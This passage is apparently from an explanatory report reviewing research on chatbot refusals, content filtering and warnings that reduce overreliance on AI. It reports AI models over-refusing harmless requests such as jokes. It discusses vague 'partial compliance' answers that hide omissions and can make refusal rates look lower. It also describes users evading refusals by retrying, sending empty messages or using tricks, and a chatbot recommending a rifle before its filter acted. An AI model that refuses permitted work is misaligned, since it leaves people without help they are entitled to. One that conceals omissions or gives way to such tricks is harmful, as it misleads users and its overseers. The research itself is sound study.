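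On average, the chatbots assisted about three quarters of the time. Perplexity did so in every answer, Meta AI in 97% and ChatGPT in 61%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time, Claude in 49 of 72 cases (68%) and My AI in 54%. With 72 answers each, chance could easily explain the difference between Claude and My AI, but not the difference between either of them and Perplexity.

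Claude also discouraged the user in 76% of its answers. In one refusal it mentioned the pattern of earlier questions, which suggests that products can use context beyond a single message. In one case, Character.AI recommended a rifle and only then displayed a notice that it had filtered the content. A filter that acts this late may register a detection, but the user has already received the answer.

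The test had no comparison group of innocent users, so a chatbot that refused every question about guns or schools would have done very well. My AI told one supposed attacker that it could not provide information about buying guns, and it might have told a hunter the same. Without similar conversations from hunters, parents and students of history, the results give something like a detection rate but no false-positive rate.

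OpenAI called the study's methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since improved its model's detection of violent content. Google said the researchers had tested an older model. Meta said it had fixed the problem and was working on recognising intent when a prompt looks harmless. The percentages are for products from late 2025, most of which have changed since.

Even for those products, the test measured only outputs. The people asking were researchers, so nobody could observe whether a refusal would have made a real attacker give up, delay or use a search engine. School maps and gun shops are easy to find without a chatbot, so for many of these questions an attacker would likely look elsewhere. CCDH pointed to real attackers who had used chatbots before attacks in Las Vegas in January 2025 and at a school in Finland that May, but those cases don't show whether a refusal would have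 changed what they did.

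## What people do when an answer is refused or content is hidden

Suppose a tenant earns too little for the flat he wants. He asks a chatbot to make him a payslip with a higher salary, and the chatbot refuses. He can respond in several ways:

| Response | What the tenant does | His plan to deceive the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Applies with his real payslip, or looks for a cheaper flat | Ends |
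| Retry | Sends the same request again, perhaps in a new chat | Continues |
| Rephrase | Asks for a sample payslip for a bookkeeping course | Continues |
| Go elsewhere | Uses another chatbot or a template from a website | Continues |
| Act without help | Edits an old payslip by hand | Continues, though the landlord may be more likely to notice |

Of the ways a user can respond to a refusal, only stopping changes their decision. The others are mostly ways of carrying on, though they might lead to a change, for instance if a second refusal gives the user time to think.

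A chatbot's provider can observe little of what people do after a refusal. If a user who asked for an altered payslip retries or rephrases on the same service, the log records it. If he gives up, opens another chatbot or edits the payslip by hand, the log ends with the refusal in each case. The log also ends there when a bookkeeping teacher who wanted an example for her class gives up, and in her case the refusal has done only harm.

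### Who keeps chatting after a refusal

Comparing people who got a refusal with people who got an answer would be misleading, because those who get refusals have usually asked for riskier things and may be more likely to leave whatever the chatbot does. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found that people talking to Koala-13b, an early open model, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. The gap shrank to about 3 points once Kireyev took account of what they had asked.

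Kireyev's method relies on the fact that language models generate text partly at random, so a model can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer the same prompt in another. For example, ten conversations with a version of GPT-4 Turbo open with an identical request for a story in which a character from *Encanto* hypnotises her cousin into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and complied once. If only chance decides who gets a refusal, the difference between what refused users and other users do next is the refusal's effect, much as in a randomised experiment.

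Few prompts have so many exact copies, so Kireyev also had to compare similar ones. The analysis covered 354,127 conversations with 15 models, from two public collections called LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and worked as follows:

1. An AI judge labelled the model's first answer in each conversation as a refusal or not.
2. Software turned the user's first message into a list of numbers representing its content. Kireyev added a risk score from OpenAI's moderation tool and kept only messages with at least a slight risk, where most refusals occur.
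3. Statistical models used the content and the risk score to estimate how likely each message was to draw a refusal, and how likely its author was to write again.
4. Kireyev used these estimates to compare refused conversations with answered ones that had started in a similar way.

The result could still be wrong if the prompts differed in a way these numbers don't measure. For example, more persistent users might use trick wording more often, and that wording might make the model more cautious.

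Some models appear in more than one set of conversations, which gave 19 groups. Thirteen of them, covering 11 models, had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of the 13, a refusal significantly reduced the share of users who sent another message. The approximate percentages in this table follow from Kireyev's estimates:

| Model and conversations | Would have continued after an answer | Continued after a refusal | Difference in percentage points |
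|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 34% | 17% | −17.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | 28% | 14% | −13.4 |
| Vicuna-33b | 30% | 18% | −11.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | 31% | 21% | −9.8 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | 18% | 10% | −7.6 |
| Vicuna-13b | 30% | 22% | −7.1 |
| GPT-4o, risky requests | 10% | 7% | −2.9 |

With the oldest GPT-4, a refusal halved the share of people who continued, but about two thirds of the people refused would have left even after an answer. The result for Vicuna-13b is the least reliable because it was no longer statistically significant when a different AI judge labelled the refusals.

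The other six groups showed no significant effect. Two of them provide little evidence, because so few people would have continued without a refusal that a refusal could not have lowered the rate by much (about 2% with GPT-4.1-mini and 3% with GPT-4o-mini in general traffic).

People using GPT-3.5 Turbo seemed 8.2 percentage points more likely to continue after a refusal, although the margin of error runs from a 5.9-point fall to a 22.2-point rise. Much of the apparent rise came from users who kept trying to get the refused answer. In this group, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model try again, and in the conversations Kireyev checked, the model often then produced what it had refused. Of the messages with text, 78% retried the request or escalated it with tricks or pressure.

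That 78% sounds like defiance, but people also tend to stay on the same subject after they get an answer. Kireyev had an AI judge sort users' next messages across all 13 groups, leaving out the empty ones:

| Next message | After a refusal | After an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats, rephrases or refines the request | 58.3% | 82.8% |
| Tries to trick or pressure the model | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Starts a new topic | 9.8% | 7.8% |
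| Complains | 8.1% | 1.0% |
| Anything else, such as thanks | 4.3% | 1.9% |

Persistence alone does not distinguish refusals from answers, since the first two rows add up to 78% after a refusal and 89% after an answer. The difference is in how often people use tricks, pressure and complaints. But these percentages aren't adjusted for differences in the original requests, and some of the people who tried tricks after a refusal had probably planned to do so from the start.

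None of this shows what anyone ended up deciding. Kireyev counted conversations, so a user who closed the chat and sent the same prompt in a new one counted as having left. This clearly happened sometimes. One user asked GPT-4 Turbo the same question twice in a month, abandoned the conversation in which the model refused, and continued the one in which it answered. In the three largest WildChat groups, roughly four fifths of the most closely matched pairs of conversations came from the same internet address. Some of the apparent departures may have been retries. The opposite mistake is also possible, because someone who stayed in the chat may have accepted the refusal and asked for something harmless instead.

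The conversations date from 2023 to mid-2025, and the models are well behind current ones. The users were also unusual, because LMSYS ran a research demonstration and WildChat offered OpenAI's models for free, so both attracted enthusiasts and people testing the models' limits. Kireyev warns against applying the figures to consumer products and suggests that companies run the method on their own logs, which costs about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations.

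This method works only if the model is inconsistent. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts so predictably that Kireyev could not get a precise estimate for it. Filters pose the same problem, because one that scores only the request will normally give identical prompts identical scores, leaving no chance variation to study. A company that wants to know how its filter affects users would need some other comparison.

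### How people rate refusals

People dislike refusals, and several studies have measured how much. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a classifier on them, and applied it to 49,938 comparisons. The classifier separated ethical refusals from technical ones, such as when the model has no access to live prices, and separated both from disclaimers, in which the model mentions a concern or limit but still attempts the task.

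| Type of answer | Share of all votes won | Share won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | Not applicable |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

Ethical refusals won 11% of votes when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompt as potentially harmful and 7% when it did not. But 70% of the ethical refusals were responses to prompts the tool did not flag, including requests for jokes and for ways to cheat in video games, so many voters may have been reacting to unnecessary refusals.

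The votes are a poor guide to whether a refusal was right. The tenant would probably vote for the model that forged his payslip, so providers should expect low ratings for correct refusals as well as mistaken ones. Voters also saw a second answer, which often contained what the refusing model had withheld, so the votes don't show what people do when they get only a refusal.

Wording affects the ratings too. Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) found in *As an AI language model, I cannot* that people rated brief refusals without a reason as more frustrating and less useful than other kinds, and generally liked refusals that steered them towards something else. In Pasch's data, longer ethical refusals won more votes. Wording may also affect behaviour. In Kireyev's logs, short refusals from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo reduced the share of people who continued by 16.6 percentage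 points and long ones by 9.6, but the margins of error overlap, so chance could explain the difference.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, compared five styles of response directly. Applied to the tenant's request, they might look like this:

| Style | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Direct refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Refusal with an explanation | "I can't make a false payslip, because using one would be fraud." |
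| Redirection | "I can't make a payslip, but I can explain how a guarantor works." |
| Partial compliance | "Payslips usually show gross pay, deductions and net pay, and layouts vary between employers." |
| Full compliance | The payslip he asked for |

The researchers recruited 480 people in the United States, and each rated eight responses. Each request was neutral in itself, such as asking for classic jokes, but came with a motive for the participant to imagine. In one version the participant was collecting jokes for a coffee-table book, and in another they wanted jokes to use against a group of people.

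Participants rated full compliance highest, even when they imagined a harmful motive, and generally rated direct refusals lowest. Partial compliance was the most popular of the other four response styles, and it lowered positive ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as direct refusal did. The imagined motive on its own explained almost none of the variation in ratings. Ratings depended most on whether the response matched what the participant had expected.

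Because participants were playing a part, nobody needed the jokes or had to act on the answer. A vague reply had no consequences for them, but it could have significant ones for a real user. The researchers couldn't confirm that people stayed in role, and the experiment ended with the rating, so it doesn't show which style would make someone drop a harmful plan.

### When an answer hides what it leaves out

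Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a way to keep users both safe and satisfied. Providers should hesitate to adopt it, because by their definition the response "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete" and contains no statement that the model is declining. Zheng and colleagues describe the result as an illusion of compliance.

People can't make an informed choice about whether to look further if they don't know that an answer leaves something out. For example, a parent who has found an open bottle of painkillers might ask an AI how much is dangerous for a child. The AI might answer vaguely that large amounts can be harmful and that it depends on the child's weight. The parent could assume that nothing more is known, and wait. A blunt refusal would be more annoying, but the parent would at least know to ask someone else.

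The best argument for vague answers is that they may reduce displacement, since someone who believes they have the full answer has no reason to try another model. But this works only on people who can't tell a complete answer from an incomplete one. The tenant will notice that he has no payslip, and a person with enough knowledge to carry out a serious attack will often notice a missing step, but the parent may not notice that anything is missing. Vagueness is therefore most likely to mislead the people who depend most on the answer.

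Vague answers also make a safeguard harder to evaluate, because a log may record them as help. Kireyev's two AI judges often disagreed about GPT-4o-mini conversations in general traffic. Of the answers that the first judge labelled refusals, the second classified 82% as compliance, probably because the model often declined softly. A provider that replaced its refusals with vague answers could report a lower refusal rate without helping users any more.

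OpenAI's Model Spec calls for safe completions in response to some harmful requests. These resemble partial compliance but have a different aim. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises the 2025 proposal for them as an argument for meeting the user's underlying need without giving harmful details. For the tenant, a safe completion might explain how to apply with a guarantor or a larger deposit. For the parent, it could give a poison helpline number and the signs that call for an ambulance. These answers are specific and useful, whereas partial compliance, as Zheng and colleagues define it, is deliberately vague. A safe completion can still leave things out without telling users, who then can't judge whether to look elsewhere.

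Most current AI models tell users when they refuse a request. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 and Grok 4.20. The models complied fully with 17% of the requests and partly with another 4%. Their refusals were usually explicit, gave an ethical reason and presented the request as wrong. The models often offered or provided a safer alternative, but did little to soften the refusal. Li and colleagues worry that this tone may shame or provoke people in sensitive situations, but they analysed only the models' wording, not users' reactions.

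A model can state a limit without accusing anyone, for example by telling the parent, "I can't give a dose, but this helpline can, and it's open now." In Pasch's data, ethical disclaimers won 27% of votes against ordinary answers, and ethical refusals won 4%. Some of those disclaimers came with only a partial or cautiously worded answer, so people seem to mind a stated limit much less when they still get some help than when they get no answer at all.

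### Taking the request to another model

Kireyev's logs stop when the user leaves, so they can't show who took the request elsewhere. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, studied this displacement with a mathematical model of users' choices. They used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate how people weigh answer quality against the possibility of a refusal, and how much they want to make risky requests. They then used the model to analyse how moderation policies affect the market shares of different AI models.

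Proprietary models gave better answers and held larger market shares, but they refused more often. This let weaker open-source models compete for users with risky requests, some of whom would accept a worse answer rather than get none. If every model had to follow the same moderation policy, the weaker models would lose this advantage, and the proprietary ones could gain more market share.

Some of the requests that a single provider's filter blocks will therefore go to a competitor. Whether this leaves people better or worse off depends partly on who switches. If the competitor's model is less strict but also less capable, someone planning harm gets worse help, so the original filter is still useful. An honest user who switches also gets worse help, and may be more likely to act on a wrong answer.

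The results suggest that a common standard set by a regulator would give people fewer places to take a refused request, but could also strengthen the largest companies. The standard would be hard to enforce on open-source models, since people can download many of them and remove the safeguards.

These results come from a model of choices, and Kireyev and Vitorino did not follow anyone from one service to another. LMArena probably makes changing models look easier than it usually is, because it shows two answers side by side. Outside LMArena, a user who wants a second opinion may need another account or a subscription, and an employee may have only one approved tool. But LMArena does not include search engines, websites or friends, so it can't show how many people would turn to those.

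Comparing counts from before and after a provider tightens its filter could give more direct evidence, but only if the counts cover more than that provider's service. If tenants' requests to one chatbot for false payslips fall by half, the tenants may have given up or found another chatbot that complies. A count of the forged payslips that letting agents receive would be more informative.

### Hidden posts on Nextdoor and Facebook

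AI models usually tell users that they are refusing, while social media platforms often hide content without telling anyone. The platforms have tested this on far more people. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a network where people talk to their neighbours under their real names.

| | First trial | Second trial |
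|---|---|---|
| Start | August 2022 | November 2023 |
| Members studied | 100,000 in the United States | 100,000 in the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia |
| What the filter hid | Comments that a member had reported and that Nextdoor's software expected moderators to remove | Posts and comments that a Google tool scored at 0.70 or more for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| When it acted | After a report, by which time many people had read the comment | Almost immediately after someone posted |
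| Effect on views | 12% fewer views of offensive comments | 95% fewer views of offensive posts |
| Main period studied | 30 days before and after joining the trial | 60 days before and after |

In each trial, half of the members had the filter and half saw everything. Grüning and Katsaros compared how often people visited, what they read, how much they posted and how often they posted something offensive. They found no significant effect on any of 11 further measures in the first trial. In the second, one of 13 changed slightly, but it measured what members saw rather than what they did: the average toxicity of the comments they read fell by 4.8% with the filter and by 2.6% without it.

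People didn't visit or post less when Nextdoor hid offensive material, which is reassuring for a platform that fears losing users. But hiding it didn't make people behave better either, which is discouraging for anyone who hoped it would. Grüning and Katsaros argue that the second trial rules out the obvious explanation that the first filter was too weak to make a difference.

The absolute numbers make that argument less convincing. Offensive posts were so rare that members without the second filter saw an average of 0.085 each in 60 days, or about one for every 12 members. The filter cut that average to 0.004 and cut views of offensive comments from 0.237 to 0.071. Together, that spared the average member about a quarter of an offensive item in two months. The first filter, which had seemed weak, spared the average member about 0.28 offensive comments in one month. The two trials defined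 "offensive" differently, so the comparison is rough, but neither filter changed most people's experience much. Grüning and Katsaros also checked members who had previously seen offensive comments and found no change in their visits or posting.

Offensive posting was also so rare that a real reduction could have gone unnoticed. The researchers calculated that they could reliably detect an effect of 0.02 standard deviations. For offensive comments in the second trial, that is about 0.001 comments per member, compared with an average of about 0.002, so a fall of a quarter might not have shown up.

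The Nextdoor trials also tested the filter's effect on readers by varying what each member saw. Members without the filter could still read insults from anyone, including members who had it. The trials could therefore show whether people write fewer insults when they see fewer, but not how they respond when a platform hides their own.

Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) studied how Facebook's moderation affected people whose comments were hidden or removed. According to Grüning and Katsaros's summary, Facebook scored comments for how likely they were to break its rules and used the score to decide whether to hide or remove them. This allowed the researchers to estimate the effect of each measure without a randomised trial. When Facebook removed a comment, it notified the commenter, who then became less likely to post similar comments. Hiding a comment without telling the commenter had no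 significant effect on either of the two outcomes they measured.

Grüning and Katsaros think the notice explains the difference. It probably contributed, since commenters can hardly learn from an intervention they don't know about. But Facebook removed the comment and sent the notice together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Commenters may also have learned to phrase violations so that Facebook's software missed them, which would reduce the number it found even if their comments were no kinder.

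### From social media to AI assistants

A refusal from an AI model resembles Facebook's notice in that the person learns they have hit a limit, but the consequences differ. People who post want an audience, and someone who loses a comment may fear losing the account next. The tenant wants a document for his own use, nobody else sees his request, and trying again usually takes him a few seconds. He may learn the rule from a notice, but he also learns that there is a limit to get around. In Kireyev's logs, about a fifth of the people who wrote something after a refusal tried to trick or pressure the model. The Facebook result is therefore only weak evidence that explaining a refusal would make AI users give up.

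An explanation is more promising for people who didn't know the rule. An employee who asks a company assistant to summarise a client's confidential file may not realise this is forbidden. A message that names the rule and points to an approved tool gives her a way to comply. If the assistant silently leaves out the client's details, she may later paste the file into her own chatbot. A message asking her to reconsider can also appear before she sends the file and breaks the rule, whereas a removal or refusal comes afterwards.

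Nextdoor's filters resemble an AI assistant that leaves something out of its answer without saying so. Few decisions on Nextdoor depended on whether a member saw a particular insult, but what an assistant omits may be something the user would have acted on. If it leaves the link to a cloned shoe shop out of its recommendations, the shopper can't click on that link, so she is protected without having to learn a rule or behave any better. Silent filtering could therefore affect decisions more with an assistant than it did on Nextdoor, particularly when the user doesn't want what it hides.

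Even then, if the assistant names no shop, the shopper will still want the shoes and may find the same cloned site through a search engine. The assistant would protect her better by telling her that the brand's old website had closed and that scammers were copying it.

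## Warnings, prompts and steps that make the user judge

A message telling a shopper that a brand's old website has closed is a form of choice support, because it helps her judge the next link she sees without blocking anything. Other forms range from a line of small print to a compulsory written answer, and they differ mainly in how much effort they require from the user.

| Form | How it should work | What it costs the user |
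|---|---|---|
| General disclaimer | Reminds the user that any answer may be wrong | A glance |
| Label that content is AI-made | Tells readers where a text or image came from | A glance |
| Stated uncertainty or source | Shows which answers need checking, or where to check them | Reading time, and more if the user opens the source |
| Prompt to reconsider | Interrupts someone who is about to act in haste | An extra click |
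| Answering first | Gets the user to form a view before seeing the AI's | The work of answering unaided |
| Written reason | Makes the user work out why a suggestion is right or wrong | In one trial, about 20 seconds per suggestion |

Warnings, prompts and steps that make the user judge should lead people to reject more of the AI's wrong answers while still accepting the right ones. A warning that made everyone ignore the AI would end overreliance, but people would also lose the good advice. A useful trial therefore gives participants both good and bad advice and measures how often they accept each. Many trials also ask people how much they trusted or liked the system, but the answers are a poor guide to their decisions.

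### Disclaimers and labels

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) describes an experiment with 400 people in the United States. They answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered each question alone, then read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had prepared good and bad advice and chose between them at random.

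One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it, because the model might not have full information about the user's situation. For a third group, the researchers highlighted words that the model had generated with less confidence. A fourth saw an argument or calculation without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves. The table shows how often people switched to the AI's answer on the LSAT questions when it differed from their own.

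| Version of the advice | Switched to correct advice | Switched to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left out | 58% | 37% |

Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio between the two columns. The evidence is weak because a difference this large would arise by chance about once in 25 times, and the researchers made dozens of comparisons. The disclaimer did not significantly improve the ratio on the jar task, and the accuracy of final answers did not differ significantly between groups on either task.

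The disclaimer was also tested under unusually favourable conditions. Everyone had already tried the question, so they could compare their own answer with the AI's. Someone who asks a chatbot first has no answer of their own to compare, and has probably seen the same disclaimer many times.

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), a classroom trial, shows that a disclaimer alone can achieve little. All the students saw a note that AI-generated content can include mistakes. Some then only had to accept or reject each of eight suggestions, four of which were deliberately flawed, and 31% of this group accepted all eight. Every group saw the note, so the trial can't show whether it helped, but it clearly did not make everyone careful.

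Labeling content as AI-made is even less likely to help a chatbot's user, who already knows where the answer came from. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, people opened the chat themselves and still followed most of its wrong advice. A label could be more informative when somebody else used the AI, for example to write a reference or summarize an employee's work. A manager who receives a labeled summary would learn that its writer may never have read the messages it summarizes.

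But the label shows only where the content came from, and AI-made content can be true. If readers trust all labelled content less, they will reject correct information along with false. Researchers can detect this only by labelling both true and false content and measuring what people do with each. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which reviews experiments on how people respond to AI errors, lists one that added sources or a general disclaimer to AI-generated misinformation. That experiment measured the accuracy of people's beliefs and whether they intended to share the content, which are only indirect measures of what people decide.

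### Stated uncertainty and sources

A statement of uncertainty can be more useful than a general disclaimer, which applies equally to every answer, because it could direct the user to the answers most likely to be wrong. On the LSAT questions, highlighting uncertain words reduced how often people followed wrong advice from 56% to 38%. They also followed less of the correct advice, though that drop was not statistically significant. In the jar task, however, highlighting significantly reduced how often people fully adopted good advice, from 47% to 30%.

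One reason may be that the highlighting was based on the probability the model gave to each word, which doesn't measure whether the answer is right. A model can split its probability between "large" and "big" when either word would be correct, and it can give high probability to every word of a false statement. Highlighting helps people separate good advice from bad only if the highlighted answers are wrong more often than the others, and a developer can check this before showing the highlighting to anyone.

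People who saw the highlighting also gave the AI significantly lower ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and how confident it made them than people who saw plain advice. The other two versions scored lower on average too. A company that chose its interface by user ratings would therefore have picked the plain version, whose users switched to wrong advice most often on the LSAT questions.

According to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), earlier studies found that expressing uncertainty can reduce people's reliance on language models, whereas explanations can increase it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that an explanation can raise trust whether or not the answer deserves it. An explanation intended to help people check an answer may therefore just make it more convincing. This is a problem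 for chatbots because they explain almost everything they say.

A source gives the user something outside the answer to check. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that sources and explanations affected reliance differently, so designers should not substitute one for the other. A source helps only if it exists, it supports the claim, and the user opens it. One of the flawed suggestions Tao and colleagues gave their students came with invented references. Some students searched for the theory and found that it did not exist, but others accepted it because, as one wrote, "extra evidence always nice".

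### A prompt to reconsider: the Twitter trial

The largest trial of a prompt took place on Twitter in early 2021. In *Reconsidering Tweets*, Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021) tested a message that asked users to reconsider an offensive reply before posting it. When a user clicked "Reply" and Twitter's software scored the text as offensive, the message showed them what they had written and let them edit, delete or send it anyway. In an earlier sample of replies that would have triggered the message, human reviewers agreed that 95% were toxic.

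The trial lasted six weeks and covered 219,052 people who had each written at least one such reply. Half of them saw the message up to twice a day, and the other half never saw it. Those who saw it sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the other group's 6.20. The total number of replies did not change significantly, so the message did not drive people out of conversations.

Of the replies that triggered the message, people sent 69% without changes, edited 22% and cancelled 9%. When the researchers compared 100 edited replies with the originals, 37 had become less offensive, 60 were just as offensive and three were worse. In many of the 60, the person had only replaced some letters of a swear word with asterisks. Overall, the message led people to cancel or tone down roughly one in six of the replies that triggered it.

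The message also seems to have affected what people wrote later. About 13% fewer people in the group with the message wrote five or more further replies that would trigger it. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that about three quarters of the fall in offensive replies came from people cancelling or rewording a reply when they saw the message, and the rest from people writing fewer offensive replies. Offensive responses from people outside the trial were also slightly less common, making up 2.9% of answers to these replies, compared with 3.1% in the other group.

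Twitter funded the study, employed all three researchers and used its own software to determine what counted as offensive. As on Facebook, some people may have just learned to avoid detection. Still, the trial is stronger evidence than a survey because it was randomised and measured what people actually sent. Nextdoor's filters, which hid offensive material from readers, had no detectable effect on what people wrote, but they didn't prompt writers to reconsider.

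A similar prompt could make an employee reconsider pasting a client's file into a public chatbot, but it is less promising when a user believes a wrong answer. People can see that an insult was a mistake once they calm down, but a shopper who trusts a fake website has no reason to change her mind until she learns something new about it.

### Answering before seeing the AI's view

A pause may be more useful if people have to think during it. Designers use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that makes people think before they can continue. The idea came from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a compulsory "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a quick judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which most later work on the subject cites.

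Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI identified the main source of carbohydrates correctly three quarters of the time. The researchers tested three forcing functions:

- People answered alone, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.
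- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Buçinca and her co-authors compared these with two ordinary designs, which showed a suggestion and an explanation immediately. One of the two also stated how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure. The analysis covered 199 people, each of whom used two designs. This table shows how well they identified the main source of carbohydrates:

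| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions helped people when the AI was wrong, but people using them still did far worse on those questions than people with no AI. Performance across all questions did not improve significantly. If it stayed about the same, people probably did slightly worse when the AI was right, so some of the benefit came from ignoring the AI more often. The case for forcing functions is therefore strongest where following a wrong suggestion does much more harm than ignoring a correct one.

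The three forcing functions did not differ significantly, so the study did not show that answering first works better than a simple wait. Stating the AI's confidence also made no significant difference. In the LSAT experiment, everyone answered first, but when plain advice was wrong and differed from people's own answer, they still switched to it more than half the time.

People rated the systems with forcing functions as more complex and trusted them slightly, but not significantly, less. Across the study, people who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, tended to perform worse. The researchers had predicted this for questions where the AI was wrong, because designs that make people think harder are less pleasant to use.

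### Giving a written reason

Answering first gives people a view of their own, but they can still drop it without thinking about why. Tao and colleagues tested whether having to write a reason would make people more careful. They ran the trial in a data science course at an American university, as part of an ordinary class on using AI feedback.

Students had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for analysing educational data. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then suggested eight changes to each proposal. On the researchers' instructions, four were sound and four were flawed in a particular way:

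- One recommended an invented or misapplied theory, with fictitious references.
- One recommended a source of data that had nothing to do with the project.
- One drew an illogical conclusion from the possible results.
- One recommended a structure that was wrong for a proposal, with the hypothesis after a long introduction.

The researchers checked a random tenth of the suggestions and found that 147 of 152 were as intended. The students did not know that some of the flaws were deliberate.

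For the main comparison, Tao and colleagues randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion, and another 65 to do the same and write a brief reason each time. One student in the second group did not finish. Another 66 students first chose whether to accept all, none or some of the suggestions, as in many commercial writing tools. A technical fault spoiled the next step for those who chose "some", so the researchers used the 66 only to see how many accepted everything.

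| | Decision only | Decision with a written reason |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted all eight suggestions | 31% | 16% |

Students who had to give reasons accepted far fewer flawed suggestions, and the difference was significant for each of the four flaws. They accepted slightly more of the sound ones, though that difference could be due to chance.

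Students who gave reasons therefore rejected suggestions more often and more accurately. Going by the percentages in the table, students who only had to decide rejected 27% of all suggestions, and about 65% of the rejected ones were flawed. Students who gave reasons rejected about 36%, and about 81% of those were flawed. The share of correct decisions, counting both acceptances and rejections, rose from 58% to about 72%.

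Making students decide on each suggestion separately seems to have had little effect unless they also had to explain their choice. When students could accept all eight suggestions at once, 32% did so, compared with 31% when they had to decide on each one.

The reasons students gave were often poor. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments like "worth adding" and "it's reasonable". Some rejected every flawed suggestion as "Not really necessary", which was the right decision but doesn't show that they had noticed the flaws. Of the students who rejected the invented theory, only 14 mentioned a factual problem. Eighteen others objected solely because it was irrelevant to their hypothesis or contradicted it. They were right to reject it, but the same reasoning would lead them to reject a real study that challenged their argument.

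The trial shows that students made better decisions, but not that they had learned to recognise bad advice. Tao and colleagues point out that students who already knew the relevant theory were best placed to notice a fake theory. Asking for reasons could therefore help well-prepared students most and widen the gap between them and other students. The trial was anonymous and did not measure what students knew beforehand, so it could not test this.

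It is also unclear why the requirement worked. It may have helped by making students spend more time on the task. Among those who did not accept every suggestion, the median time was about five minutes when they had to give reasons and two when they did not. A future trial could test this explanation by giving one group an unrelated writing task of the same length. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that something was wrong. Suspicion is probably not the whole explanation, because they did not reject more of the sound suggestions.

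Half the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce. With fewer flaws, students would have less reason to stay alert, and the same number of written reasons would prevent fewer mistakes. The exercise was ungraded, took place once and ended when students accepted or rejected the suggestions, so it doesn't show whether the final proposals were better.

What people have to explain may matter as much as having to explain at all. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth got no questions.

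People who got the assumption questions missed significantly fewer of the errors than people who got the what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found that the assumption questions made people less likely to judge the plans correctly. The results are too inconsistent to recommend either kind of question. Participants rated the combination of both kinds as the most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce overreliance either.

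### An assistant that asks questions instead of answering

The assistant itself can also ask the questions. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research organisation that applies psychology to policy, tested this in August 2025 with adults in Britain and the United States. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) covers 3,793 people who faced a series of imagined decisions, each designed to trigger a well-known bias. BIT randomly assigned them to four groups:

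- The first had no AI.
- The second could click to chat with an assistant called Pip, which ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.
- The third had Pip's advice as part of every question. BIT describes this both as advice shown by default and as a requirement to send Pip a message before answering.
- The fourth was like the third, except that Pip had instructions to ask questions that encouraged reflection and not to give an answer.

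For each bias, BIT varied a detail that should not affect the decision and measured how much it did. A larger number in this table means a stronger bias:

| Bias | What BIT measured | No AI | Pip's advice with every question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy effect | Fall in the share choosing a cheap magazine subscription after BIT added a poor-value expensive one | 10 points | 30 points |
| Sunk cost | Rise in the share keeping a hotel room, instead of a better free one, when they had already paid in full | 29 points | 16 points |
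| Outcome bias | Rise in the share choosing the less reliable route after bad luck on the better one | 32 points | 10 points |
| Anchoring | Rise in the median estimate of daily births in the United States after a random high number instead of a low one | About 24,000 | About 2,000 |

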